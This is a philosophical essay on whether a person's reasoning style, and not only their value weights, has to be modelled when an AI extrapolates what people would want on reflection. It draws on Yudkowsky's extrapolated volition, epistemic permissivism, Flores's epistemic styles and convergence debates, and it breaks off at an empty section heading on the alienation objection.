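# Is Reasoning Style a Person-Specific Input to Moral Deliberation?

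## What it means to split moral deliberation into shared reasoning and personal weights

Moral deliberation is the thinking by which a person arrives at a view about what is right or what is worth wanting. It draws on reasons, or *considerations*, which are facts or claims that count for or against a conclusion, such as a promise somebody made, an injury that is likely to follow, or a stranger's need. A consideration's *weight* is how much it counts for a given person when it conflicts with other considerations. Two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree because one gives more weight to a promise. They can also disagree because they think differently. One may look for counterexamples while the other trusts a first impression, and the same argument may persuade only one of them. A person's *reasoning style* is their characteristic way of handling considerations and arguments,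 including what they look for, what persuades them, and when they stop.

The *split assumption* is that moral deliberation consists of reasoning that everyone shares plus a small set of weights that differ from person to person. It leaves out reasoning style. If the assumption is right, anyone who had the shared reasoning and a list of Ana's weights could work out what Ana would conclude without reproducing her thinking. If it is wrong, two people with the same weights and the same information can reflect carefully and honestly and still reach different conclusions.

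The assumption matters a lot to AI safety proposals in which a powerful AI would act on what people would want after reflection, rather than on what they ask for today. These proposals require some person or system to work out what people would want.

### Extrapolated volition

The best-known of these proposals comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want after a specified *idealization*, an imagined improvement such as having more information or thinking for longer. In Fred's case, the idealization is just learning that the diamond is in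 box B.

Extrapolating Fred's volition is harder if the question is what a friendly AI's code should look like and Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. To answer, he would need years of education, skills he lacks, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expects that different possible future Freds would write different code, and wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them. Philosophers have a related objection, that an idealized reasoner is no longer the same person. In the full idealization, people know more, think faster, become more like the people they wish they were, and grow up further together. "Coherent" means that the AI then acts only where many people's extrapolated volitions agree strongly enough.

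Yudkowsky's "dynamic" is a procedure that takes in knowledge about Fred and returns an estimate of Fred's volition. The input can be either a complete readout of Fred's brain-state or an approximate model of his mind-state. A complete readout contains whatever makes Fred stubborn or easily led, even if nobody has a name for it, but an approximate model contains only what its builder put in, so the builder has to know in advance which features of Fred change the answer. Under the split assumption this would be easy, because Fred's personal weights would be enough.

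Yudkowsky's 2004 paper includes more than shared reasoning and personal weights. Its extrapolation process runs through the psychology of human decision-making, in which he includes moral argument, emotion and the ideas people argue over together. To extrapolate what someone would think, he described using a detailed model of that person's mind. The model is meant to approximate how the real person's opinions would change if they were given new knowledge, spent a year thinking, or had fifty years to grow up. He allowed for a chain of moral logic so compelling that every open-minded listener must follow it, which would be purely shared reasoning, but he did not expect to find one.

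A later statement of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, names three directions in which to extrapolate a person: gaining true beliefs, considering more arguments and assessing their validity, and gaining self-knowledge and self-control. Whether reasoning style matters in the second depends on what "assessing" means. Suppose a man wants revenge on the Capulet family, and a long discussion of what revenge does to civilizations over time might change his mind. Whether it does depends on both the argument and him. If validity is a matter of standards that everyone shares, the AI can check the argument without considering how he reasons. But if the argument is assessed by his own sense of what makes a good one, his reasoning style is an input.

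Some of the reasoning in moral deliberation does seem to be the same for everyone. *Position* (2026), a paper on aiming AI at people's aspirations rather than their flaws, points out that extrapolation presupposes accuracy and competence, and that both can be checked against the outside world today. This is a fair point about facts, since box B contains the diamond no matter who is asking, but it is less useful for deciding how far a moral argument should move someone. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats extrapolated volition as a forerunner of its own programme, does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

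### The trouble with running a copy

With enough computing power, an AI could skip the theory, simulate Fred, idealized as required, and see what he ends up wanting. The objection is that the simulation might itself be a person.

In a 2008 essay, *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky compares predicting people with predicting planets. Astronomers made precise predictions only when they followed a simplified planet moment by moment. The most precise model of a human may likewise be a simulation, one detailed enough to be a person in its own right. If such a model of Yudkowsky were asked whether it is conscious, it would say yes, for much the same reasons he would. An AI that tests millions of hypotheses about people and discards the bad ones may be creating and killing millions of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mindcrime". Extrapolation looks like a bad case of it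 because it requires long simulations, possibly covering decades of subjective time, repeated along many possible branches.

The essay's proposed remedy is a test for models that are definitely not people. The test must return 1 for every person and may return either 1 or 0 for anything else, so any model that gets a 0 is safe to run. Yudkowsky had no useful test to offer. Leaving the problem to the AI would not avoid it, because the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious.

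The 2004 paper treats the same worry more calmly. Yudkowsky observes there that people imagine one another all the time without creating anyone, and that an approximate model might be enough. A ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately the AI can predict any one individual but still let it predict the population. In his example, the AI is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposition. He also warns that the ban could bias the results, most awkwardly on the question of which simulations are sentient.

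If reasoning style matters, going from individuals to populations helps less than it might seem to. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that the AI makes for everyone, such as assuming that people change their minds more readily than they do.

The split assumption is attractive because engineers could build the shared reasoning once, examine that one design closely for signs of consciousness, and then give it each person's weights. A short list of weights can't be hurt, but the shared reasoner might be. Yudkowsky notes that an element of a model marked "abstract" is still a working part of a computation, and the whole system may be sentient regardless. With the split, engineers would have this problem with one model instead of with billions, each built to resemble somebody. The *residual simulation* is whatever part of a person's own thinking the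 AI must still run step by step because the shared reasoning and weights don't capture it. Its size depends on how finely one has to model a person, from a few numbers up to a whole brain.

### Three models of a deliberating person

It helps to write the possibilities down. In the *weights-only model*, which is the split assumption in symbols,

conclusion = R(considerations, weights)

R stands for the reasoning, and it is the same function for everyone. Only the weights are personal.

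The shared reasoning, R, has to do more than add up weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes a case in which someone who has promised to meet a friend at a café passes a burning building with a child inside. If the reason to rescue the child weighs 100 units and the reason to keep the promise weighs 25, the rescue takes priority. But some facts matter without having any weight of their own. The fact that a promise was coerced may not be a reason to do anything, but it can stop the promise from being a reason. Other facts, called attenuators, only weaken a reason. The entry is about the moral weight of reasons, while the split assumption is about the weights a particular person gives them, but the same structure applies. A defender of the split can include the rules for coerced promises in R, provided everyone applies them in the same way.

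Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, state the additive part precisely. Each reason gets a positive or negative number, which may differ between people. A person prefers one option to another just when the motivating reasons that are true of the first have a higher total than those true of the second. Someone who gives 2 to "health care is available to everyone" and 1 to "health care is cheap for me" will prefer a universal, expensive system to a cheap one that leaves people out, by 2 to 1.

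Dietrich and List treat additive weights as a special case. In their general theory, a person ranks whole combinations of reasons, and a reason need not count for the same amount in every combination. With twenty reasons, additive weighting requires only twenty weights, while the general theory has more than a million combinations to rank. To say that people have a small set of personal weights is therefore already a strong claim, even without any claim about reasoning style.

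*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) criticizes the common practice of starting from simple forms when modeling moral choices, because the usual models, including linear ones, often fail to capture the shortcuts people use, for instance when deciding which patient should get an available kidney. Someone who compares two patients on one feature and stops there does not add up weighted features. A weighted sum may still match many of that person's choices but go wrong when the cases change.

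The *fixed-style model* gives R another input:

conclusion = R(considerations, weights, settings)

A *style setting* is a number that describes one aspect of a person's reasoning style, such as how strong an argument must be before they change their mind. Everyone still shares R, and each person's settings do not change while they reflect.

In the *updating model* they do not stay put. Write t for a step of reflection and U for the rule by which an argument changes the person who hears it:

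(weights, settings) at step t+1 = U(weights and settings at step t, argument met at step t)

The conclusion is then R applied to whatever weights and settings the person has at the end.

*A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) aims to help a decision-maker reach the judgments she would hold after considering all the relevant arguments. One argument "trumps" another if it makes the other ineffective *in her eyes*, whether or not it should. Suppose someone argues for option A because it beats option B on every criterion on a list, and someone else replies that the list leaves out fairness. The reply trumps the original argument if she cares about fairness, but may stop doing so if she later changes her mind about that. Her "perspective" is everything that fixes her reactions at a given moment, including her mood and the arguments she has in mind. A new argument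 can move her to a new perspective.

If nothing ever trumps an argument from any perspective a person might take up, its standing does not depend on her route through the other arguments. The remaining arguments allow *path dependence*, meaning that the endpoint of reflection can depend on the order in which she met the considerations. Cailloux and Meinard are careful not to claim that anyone could list what a perspective contains. This is reasonable because they can put arguments to the person and ask her. An AI meant to replace her with a handful of settings could not do this.

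Other writers focus on how people change. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the problem of finding out what people want from the "dynamic" problem that what they want changes. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them. Neither point rules out compact models. Dietrich and List describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and turns from making money to charity. Their theory can explain this without changing how he weighs reasons, because new reasons have begun to motivate him and he weighs them as he would have before. But the theory has no rule for which reasons will begin to motivate a particular person after a crash.

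### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben have each promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. Each then learns that a neighbour needs a lift to hospital at the same time. Both give the promise a weight of 0.6 and the neighbour's welfare 0.4, so both lean towards keeping the promise. Then they hear an argument that this promise should count half as much as usual because the friend has found other helpers. Both find the argument 75% convincing.

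Ana revises her view when an argument reaches 60%. Her weight on the promise drops to 0.3 while her weight on welfare stays at 0.4, so she now favours driving the neighbour. Ben revises only at 90%, so his weights remain 0.6 for the promise and 0.4 for welfare, and he goes to carry boxes.

The weights-only model cannot produce this result. Ana and Ben have the same considerations and weights, so any function R gives the same output for both and gets at least one of them wrong.

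A defender of the split can reasonably reply by counting the threshold as another parameter. The list (0.6, 0.4, 60%) then represents Ana, and (0.6, 0.4, 90%) represents Ben. The shared reasoning compares each argument with the threshold, adjusts the weight if the argument passes, and picks the heavier side. This fixed-style model gives up the claim that only weights are personal, but the practical proposal still works because three numbers can represent Ben without anyone having to simulate him.

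One way the reply can fail is by allowing unlimited settings, since any difference between two people can then become a setting. At the extreme, the "settings" are a complete readout of the brain and the "shared reasoning" is physics, which makes the split true but useless. For the reply to have content, the settings must be few, and they must predict cases that weren't used to estimate them. If Ben's threshold is 90% for arguments about promises, 50% for arguments about animals and 70% for anything his sister says, it only records what he did.

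The 75% may also depend on the person. The example gives Ana and Ben that figure, but in life someone has to hear the argument and judge how convincing it is. If Ana's 75% draws on her memory of a friend who once let her down, then it depends on a good deal that is particular to her. Thinking of arguments can depend on the person too. Ben, left alone for a week, might think of an answer that never occurs to Ana.

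Change over time threatens the defender's position less than it seems to. Suppose Ana becomes warier each time she revises a view, so her threshold for accepting an argument rises by 20 points. She will hear two arguments, the 75% one for halving the promise's weight and a 70% one for halving welfare's. If she hears the argument about the promise first, she accepts it, her threshold rises from 60% to 80%, she rejects the other argument, and welfare wins by 0.4 to 0.3. In the opposite order, she halves welfare's weight, rejects the argument about the promise, and keeps her word by 0.6 to 0.2. Her conclusion depends on the order, but anyone can work it out on paper without consulting her. Path dependence defeats the defender's position only if the rule for updating is peculiar to Ana and too intricate to write down.

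The threshold and weights still have to be inferred from behaviour. Ben's conduct on Saturday would also fit a Ben who has Ana's 60% threshold but weights the promise at 0.7 and welfare at 0.3. He accepts the argument, which lowers the promise's weight to 0.35, but the promise still wins. One more observation could distinguish him from the stubborn Ben. If both found an argument for halving the promise's weight 95% convincing, the stubborn Ben would go to the neighbour, while the other would still keep his promise. One observation is enough only because the example allows so few combinations of threshold and weights.

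Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without such limits, even perfect knowledge of everything a person would do tells us nothing about what they want. They divide a human being into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and bias. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply output the behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because some of the simplest are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, which is about as simple as the sensible explanation, all the person's wants are reversed and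 they plan to get the opposite of what they want.

The theorem concerns only behaviour, so we can still ask Ben how he thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which parts of a person count as values and which as error, and that observation alone cannot supply them. If Ben's 90% threshold is an error that faster and better thinking would cure, an idealized Ben lowers it and agrees with Ana. If it is part of how he takes his word seriously, idealization should leave it unchanged. Yudkowsky would refer the question back to Ben, since on his account a person's volition should include only what they would want it to include, and extrapolation has to start from the current self. But Ben would answer using his current 90% threshold, so any argument for lowering it would first have to meet it.

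## Philosophical arguments over whether there is one right way to reason

Ben's 90% threshold can be an error only if some other threshold is right. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, argue over a general version of this problem, which is whether two fully rational people with the same evidence must believe the same thing.

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defines *uniqueness* as the claim that, for any body of evidence and any proposition, a rational person with that evidence can take only one attitude to the proposition. The attitude might be belief, suspended judgment, or a confidence of 78%. *Permissivism* is the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response.

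Both sides can agree that people reason differently, but they disagree about how much of the difference would remain if everyone reasoned perfectly. If uniqueness is true, Ana and Ben can't both be right to respond as they do to the same argument, and an AI that idealized them would remove the difference along with their other mistakes. If permissivism is true, both might keep their reasoning styles after idealization, and the AI would need to know what those styles are.

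### The case for each side

The intuitive case for permissivism rests on examples. Schoenfield borrows one from Gideon Rosen, about paleontologists who have studied the same evidence and disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It is hard to believe that everyone outside one camp is irrational. One reply, which Schoenfield takes from Alvin Goldman, is that people rarely share all their evidence, since even jurors who hear the same testimony have different life experiences.

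Schoenfield answers that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers, which paleontologists can easily share. She adds that if every difference in experience counted as relevant evidence, we could not say that a paleontologist has more evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio. Her answer works well for dinosaurs but less well for morality. Somebody who has nursed a dying parent may have learned something relevant to euthanasia that isn't in any book, so Goldman's explanation could account for a good deal of moral disagreement.

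Schoenfield also objects that, if uniqueness is true, there is an exact number of black ravens a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. Suppose the number is 28. Our ability to draw inferences and spot bad arguments does not seem enough to tell us that 27 would have been too few. Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would fix such numbers, and failed. A defender of uniqueness can say that the right number exists even though nobody can detect it, but engineers could not use an undetectable standard to build the shared reasoning, R.

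The main argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Roger White imagines that the evidence permits both believing and disbelieving some claim, and that there are two pills, one that makes a person believe it and one that makes them disbelieve it. If both attitudes are equally rational, the person might as well take a pill at random as study the evidence. But studying the evidence is a better way to find out the truth.

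Schoenfield replies that rational people can have different *epistemic standards*, which she treats as functions from evidence to beliefs. Part of having a standard is trusting it to lead to the truth. A random pill might give someone a belief that conflicts with their standards, or replace those standards with ones they now trust less. Either way, looking at the evidence is better by their current standards. They can think other people's standards are just as rational as their own but less likely to lead to the truth.

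According to Ye (2019), defenders of uniqueness object that this only moves the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards. Schoenfield concedes that nobody has an independent reason to trust their own standards, but points out that believers in uniqueness have the same problem, because they have to use their own standards to work out which standards are uniquely rational. The charge of arbitrariness therefore applies about equally to both views, which leaves an AI with no neutral way to choose between Ana's standards and Ben's.

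Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, also thinks Schoenfield's answer fails, and proposes that the standards a person may use depend on their cognitive abilities. If so, Yudkowsky's idealization, which makes people know more and think faster, could remove the differences in ability that made different standards permissible.

People often get their standards from the community they grew up in, and Schoenfield asks what they should do when they learn this. In one case, a logic teacher tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, slips a student a drug that makes people get logic problems wrong. A student who finds out should lose confidence in her answer. In another, a woman learns that she finds the arguments for God convincing only because of her religious upbringing, and that elsewhere she would have become an atheist on the same evidence. Schoenfield thinks this woman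 may keep her belief, provided either upbringing would have given her rational standards. Schoenfield assumes, without arguing for it, that religion meets this condition. Arbital's version of extrapolated volition includes self-knowledge among its improvements. If Schoenfield is right, that improvement alone would not make people discard the standards they grew up with.

Forrester's (2023) *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* defends uniqueness but acknowledges that a single permissive case would refute it. But one odd case about ravens would matter little to anyone who wanted to extrapolate Ben. For that purpose, it matters how common such cases are and why people's standards differ.

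### Seeking truth and avoiding error

William James identified one source of difference in how people reason in *The Will to Believe*, the title essay of his 1897 book. He observed that knowing the truth and avoiding error are separate aims, since someone who believes nothing avoids every error but misses every truth. People have to balance the two, and they can't determine the right balance from evidence alone.

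A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose a true belief is worth T to somebody, a false belief costs F, and suspending judgment is worth nothing either way. If the evidence makes a claim probable to degree p, believing it has an expected value of pT − (1 − p)F. This is above zero when

p > F / (T + F)

Suppose that "75% convincing" means a 75% chance that the argument is sound. Ana's threshold of 60% then fits someone for whom a false belief is 1.5 times as bad as a true one is good. Ben's threshold of 90% fits someone for whom it is nine times as bad. Neither has made a mistake in logic. This ratio of F to T looks like a weight, though it applies to truth and error rather than to promises and welfare, so a defender of the split assumption could add it to the list as one more number.

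James also held that leaving a question open is itself a decision and risks losing the truth. On Saturday, for example, Ben does not accept the argument about the promise, so he keeps his old weights and goes to carry boxes, which is as definite an outcome as driving to the hospital. James was defending religious faith, and he limited his claim to choices that are forced and momentous, that the intellect cannot settle, and in which both hypotheses are "live".

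A live hypothesis is one that strikes a particular person as a real possibility. James says that liveness is a relation to the individual thinker, not a property of the hypothesis. Differences in liveness are harder to model than differences in the ratio of F to T, because if an idea never strikes Ben as a real possibility, he never estimates its probability and has nothing to compare with his threshold.

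Differences in how people weigh gaining truth against avoiding error also explain only some disagreements. Jackson (2026), in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, notes that Richard Pettigrew's modern version of James's idea can make the difference between believing and suspending judgment, but not between believing and disbelieving. Suppose being right has value T and being wrong has value −F. When a claim is 75% probable, disbelieving it has an expected value of 0.25T − 0.75F, which is lower than the value of believing it whatever T and F are. Two people who take opposite sides must therefore differ in something else, such as how strongly they think the evidence supports the claim.

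Jackson thinks that opposite beliefs can both be rational options, even for one person. In her example, an investor is judging whether a startup will succeed. The founders are strong, and experienced investors have committed money, but the market is crowded, the growth figures may be inflated, and trusted advisers disagree. Jackson argues that the investor can rationally believe the company will succeed, believe it will fail, or suspend judgment, because such different kinds of evidence do not combine straightforwardly. She acknowledges that most philosophers, including many who accept permissivism between people, reject such options. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism*, a 2026 paper, defends the same view, arguing that the usual arguments for permissivism between people also apply within one person.

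If Jackson is right and moral questions are like the startup case, a complete list of Ana's weights and settings might not determine what she would rationally conclude. A full simulation of her would produce an answer, but she could have reached a different one without reasoning any worse.

### Epistemic styles

In *Epistemic Styles*, Carolina Flores leaves open which responses to evidence are rational and asks why people's responses differ. The simplest explanation is that they have different beliefs about the topic or that someone has made a mistake, as when two diners disagree about how to split a restaurant bill. But this doesn't explain why a gritty person and a defeatist respond differently to the same setback when both started out believing they would succeed and agree about what success depends on. The defeatist stops believing, while the gritty person would need far more evidence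 to do so. They differ in their *evidential thresholds*, meaning how much evidence it takes to change their minds.

Flores calls such features epistemic parameters, which are style settings in the sense used here. James's balance between truth and error is another. Flores offers a choice between gaining 101 true beliefs along with 100 false ones and gaining no beliefs. By the calculation above, a person should accept only if a false belief is less than 1.01 times as bad as a true one is good, so both Ana and Ben would refuse. Other settings concern what people find persuasive and whom they trust. Some prefer a theory with few assumptions, while others will accept a complicated one that fits more of the data. Some give much more weight to a statistical survey than to first-hand testimony, and others do the opposite.

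Flores argues that one setting is not enough even for grit. Besides demanding more evidence before they give up, gritty people often explain away bad news, discount the opinions of those who doubt them, and pay attention to signs of success. A high threshold can't account for these habits, because it has no effect until a piece of evidence has arrived. In the worked example, Ben waits for arguments and scores them. If he went looking for reasons to keep his word, he would come across different arguments.

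Flores therefore defines an *epistemic style* as a way of interacting with evidence that expresses a unified set of parameters. One of her examples is the paranoid style, in which people suspect that things are not as they appear and need a lot of evidence to change their minds. Another is the style of the self-described rationalist community, whose members aim to reason according to the laws of probability, value data, explore unpopular hypotheses, and are skeptical of personal testimony. A third is a style that the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins attributes to Black feminists in the United States, who give particular credence to lived experience and develop new claims through dialogue. The parameters in a style may go together because of a single trait, such as suspiciousness, or because a community teaches them together.

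If settings come in packages, modeling a person is easier than the length of the list suggests, because an AI could identify someone's style from a few answers and guess the other settings. Flores argues from examples, though, and does not measure how strongly the settings correlate. She also cautions that a style usually allows several responses to the same evidence, and that someone with a paranoid style may be too tired to think of a conspiracy.

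Flores also holds that people put styles on and take them off, which makes it harder to treat style as specific to a person. She is responding to social psychology research on how much mood, framing and moderate social pressure change what people do. If those effects are large, few people have traits such as open-mindedness in every setting. The same woman may handle evidence one way in a philosophy seminar and another way at a bar with friends. Good moods tend to make people more exploratory and bad moods more critical. According to Flores, the situation brings out a style, which then governs how the person treats the evidence.

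For extrapolation, this means that Ben has several lists of settings and some rule for switching between them. His earlier need for separate thresholds for promises, animals and his sister was a bad sign because those thresholds merely recorded what he had done. If a few recognizable situations each bring out a whole style, the variation would be more orderly and might help predict something new. But whoever specifies the idealization also has to choose the situation in which Ben reflects. "More time to think" leaves that choice open, and Ben could end up reasoning differently after fifty years of thought in a seminar room than after fifty years of talk among friends.

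### Are styles just beliefs?

Flores considers the objection that a threshold must in the end be either a mistake or a belief. A gritty person might, for instance, have an implicit belief about how much evidence justifies giving up. She leaves this open, since nobody has established that thresholds respond to evidence as beliefs do. But she argues that even if thresholds are beliefs, the simple explanation would have to change to include beliefs about how to handle evidence as well as beliefs about the topic.

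The objection would support the split assumption if better information corrected these extra beliefs and led people to agree. That requires a correct threshold, which permissivists deny exists. Counting Ben's 90% threshold as a belief doesn't show that it is false.

Bayesians, who hold that people should update their confidence by Bayes' theorem, have a stronger reply. For someone who follows the theorem,

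new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the likelihoods count as part of what a person believes, then prior beliefs and evidence together determine a single response, and style seems to have no role. Flores remarks in a footnote that a Bayesian who doesn't count likelihoods as beliefs can hold that a person's style determines them.

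Suppose Ana and Ben are both 50% confident that the residents of a shelter get enough to eat. A survey of residents suggests that they do, but a former resident tells Ana and Ben in person that they do not. Ana thinks the survey result is four times as likely if the residents get enough to eat, and the testimony only 1.25 times as likely if they don't. Ben has the two figures the other way round. Ana's odds become 4 ÷ 1.25, or 3.2 to 1, so her confidence rises to 76%. Ben's odds become 1.25 ÷ 4, so his confidence falls to 24%. They now disagree, even though they started with the same confidence, had the same evidence, and used the same rule to update.

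This supports the fixed-style model. Bayes' theorem can serve as the shared reasoning and the likelihoods as the personal settings, and the order of the evidence doesn't matter because the likelihoods are multiplied. But every possible piece of evidence needs its own likelihoods, so the list of settings is short only if a simple pattern, such as trusting surveys, generates them. If Ben changes style halfway through, his likelihoods change too, and the order may matter. The theorem also applies only to evidence people already have and hypotheses they have already thought of, so it doesn't cover which questions they ask or which explanations occur to them.

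### Would fully rational people agree about morality?

Ana and Ben could go to the shelter and count the meals, whatever their reasoning styles. A moral disagreement may have no such check, so people's ways of reasoning could matter more and for longer.

Michael Smith argued in 1994 that fully rational people would converge, even in what they desire. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines Smith's argument from history. People once had entrenched disagreements about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights, and moral argument helped to end them. Smith thinks the best explanation is that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reasoning alone can establish. He thinks the disagreements that remain can often be explained in ways that make them less threatening to his view, such as by poor reasoning, stubbornness or ignorance of the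 facts.

Smith's claim is much stronger than the split assumption. If fully rational people would desire the same things, then personal weights would disappear along with differences in style, and Ana and Ben would agree about Saturday once each had reasoned well enough. An AI with a correct account of full rationality would need, at most, information about their circumstances.

Hassan grants for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, but doubts that good arguments caused this. A gifted speaker can win people over with a bad argument. Dominant groups can deprive minorities of the means to maintain their own moral views. People also dislike standing out. In an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. At first they perceived very different movements, but their judgments converged when they had to describe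 the movement in front of the group.

Sherif's result also raises a concern about Yudkowsky's proposal, which idealizes people as having "grow[n] up further together". If they came to agree through conformity, the AI would count their agreement as coherence. Hassan's objection shows that a history of growing agreement supports Smith only if historians can establish that people changed their minds for good reasons, but it does not show that Smith is wrong.

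Bernard Williams was more skeptical. In a 1985 passage that Hassan quotes, he accepts that people might come to agree in ethics, but denies that their agreement would show how things really are, as agreement in science can. In the version of his account of reasons for action that Ohta quotes in *Reasons and the form of practical identity*, a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from that person's existing motives.

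The route has to be sound, so people can be wrong about their own reasons. Fred, for example, believes he has a reason to choose box A because he is mistaken about where the diamond is. On Ohta's reading, a person also doesn't have to be likely to think the route through, as long as they could in a suitably idealized sense. Ben may therefore have a reason to drive his neighbour to hospital even if he would never arrive at it by himself, so a forecast of what he would conclude may differ from what he has reason to do.

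Up to this point, Williams's view is compatible with the split assumption, since each person supplies the motives and sound deliberation could be the same for everyone. But Williams also held, as Ohta stresses, that critical reflection can change a person's motives and so give them new reasons. A man who starts thinking about how to keep a promise may come to care about his neighbour in a new way, and his next round of thinking begins from there. The motives he started with don't determine where his deliberation will end. This kind of deliberation fits the updating model, and whether a compact model can capture it depends on whether people's motives change according to a common rule. Ohta raises but postpones the question of what makes practical reasoning sound, and without an answer we can't use Williams's account to determine how much of the route is shared.

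### Reflection without moral facts

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill ask whether people with far more time, wealth and intelligent advice than we have would come to agree about what makes the future good. Their essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect intelligent advice to clear up factual disagreements and errors that people recognize once someone points them out, but they doubt that this would be enough to bring agreement.

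They consider what follows if there are no moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. The right outcome for a person might then be the one that an idealized version of that person would prefer. Everyone would reach the same outcome only if their ways of idealizing all led to it. One could insist that a single way of idealizing is objectively correct, but people who give up on objective moral facts usually do so because they distrust the idea of objective correctness in ethics, so they have little reason to accept an objectively correct procedure for reflection. If each person instead reflects in the way they now prefer, the procedures will differ.

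Moorhouse and MacAskill list some of the choices a procedure has to make. People must decide how to resolve conflicts among their preferences, and whether to care about consistency at all. They must also decide how much to trust an intuition that contradicts a simple theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Several of these are matters of reasoning style. What people find persuasive is part of their *argument sensitivity*, meaning how far a given argument moves their judgment and how well they tell strong arguments from weak ones. On this account, such differences help define the person's idealized view, so an AI could not remove them as noise.

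Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking to explain why present agreement is weak evidence. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. They also picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. In a pure random walk, the typical distance between two people grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. If something also pulls them towards a common point at every step, the distance levels off.

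Shared human psychology might pull people toward agreement even without moral facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this pull is far too weak, and compare it to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. They think so partly because they require so much agreement. They argue elsewhere that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible, so two people who both become classical utilitarians and want to maximize happiness may still disagree enough about which experiences are best to lose most of that value. Predicting whether Ben will help his neighbour requires much less precision.

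The argument shows that people's reflections could reach different conclusions, not that they will. It also leaves open how much information would be needed to follow each person's reasoning. If the listed choices are parameters in the mathematical sense, an AI could estimate them for each person and then run the part of the process that everyone shares. Researchers can use computer models to explore when simulated reflection converges, but they need some measurements of people to learn how strong the tendency to converge is.

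### Reasoning that only humans share

The debate so far has mostly been about whether all rational beings would reason alike. The split assumption is a weaker claim, because it could be true if humans share a way of reasoning that other intelligent minds do not.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, takes this possibility seriously in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He describes philosophy as, among other things, the way we decide how to extend our concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers typically go back and forth between intuitions about cases and general principles, adjusting both until they fit together in a *reflective equilibrium*. Philosophers who reach this point can still disagree about which way of fitting intuitions and principles together to endorse.

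One of Carlsmith's examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to that case, but we might still care that an AI does it in *our* way, even if we can't say exactly what our way is. Carlsmith therefore writes of "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy, meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. If parts of it depend on contingent facts about human psychology, then teaching it to an AI is more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to reason in this way, and his main worry is whether they will be disposed to.

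This gives a defender of the split assumption a fallback that does not depend on Smith or on uniqueness, since R could be peculiar to our species and still be the same for every human. But Carlsmith points out that different people might endorse different ways of doing philosophy even after reflection, just as they have different values. He treats this as another version of the familiar problem of deciding whose values an AI should follow, and does not try to settle it.

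A commenter on the essay argues that much of human philosophy must be wrong because people disagree so much, and that an AI would seemingly have to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of them, or find some compromise. A permissivist would reject the inference from disagreement to error, but the AI would face the same choice even if nobody had made an error.

Carlsmith also doubts that we can always separate a person's starting point from their method, a distinction central to the split assumption. Suppose Ana and Ben both value honesty, and each considers a reply that is literally true but meant to mislead. Ana decides that it is dishonest and Ben decides that it is not. They may have started with different concepts of honesty, in which case the difference belongs with their values. Or they may have started with the same concept, which Ben extended by looking for a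 simple rule about false statements while Ana relied on her intuition about the case. The difference would then belong with their reasoning styles. On Carlsmith's view, there may be no clear line between the two, in which case more information about Ana and Ben would not tell us where to draw it.

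## The objection that an idealized reasoner is no longer the same person

An idealization could give Ben more information without changing how he thinks. But if it also makes him quicker, more imaginative and more willing to change his mind, it replaces some of the thinking that makes a conclusion his. According to the *alienation objection*, the real Ben may then have no reason to accept the idealized reasoner's verdict.

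The objection doesn't depend on a theory of personal identity. People often take advice from a sister or a doctor, and they may ignore what they wrote at fifteen. But an AI acting on Ben's extrapolated volition would treat the idealized Ben's view as settling what Ben should value, which gives that view much more authority than advice has.

Philosophers developed the objection in debates about what makes a life go well for the person living it. *Full-information accounts* hold that what is good for someone is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Ben's own good is only one of the things he has to consider on Saturday, so these accounts cover only part of his moral deliberation. But they also appeal to an improved version of the person, whose wants then count for the original.

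### Whether the idealized self can reach the real one

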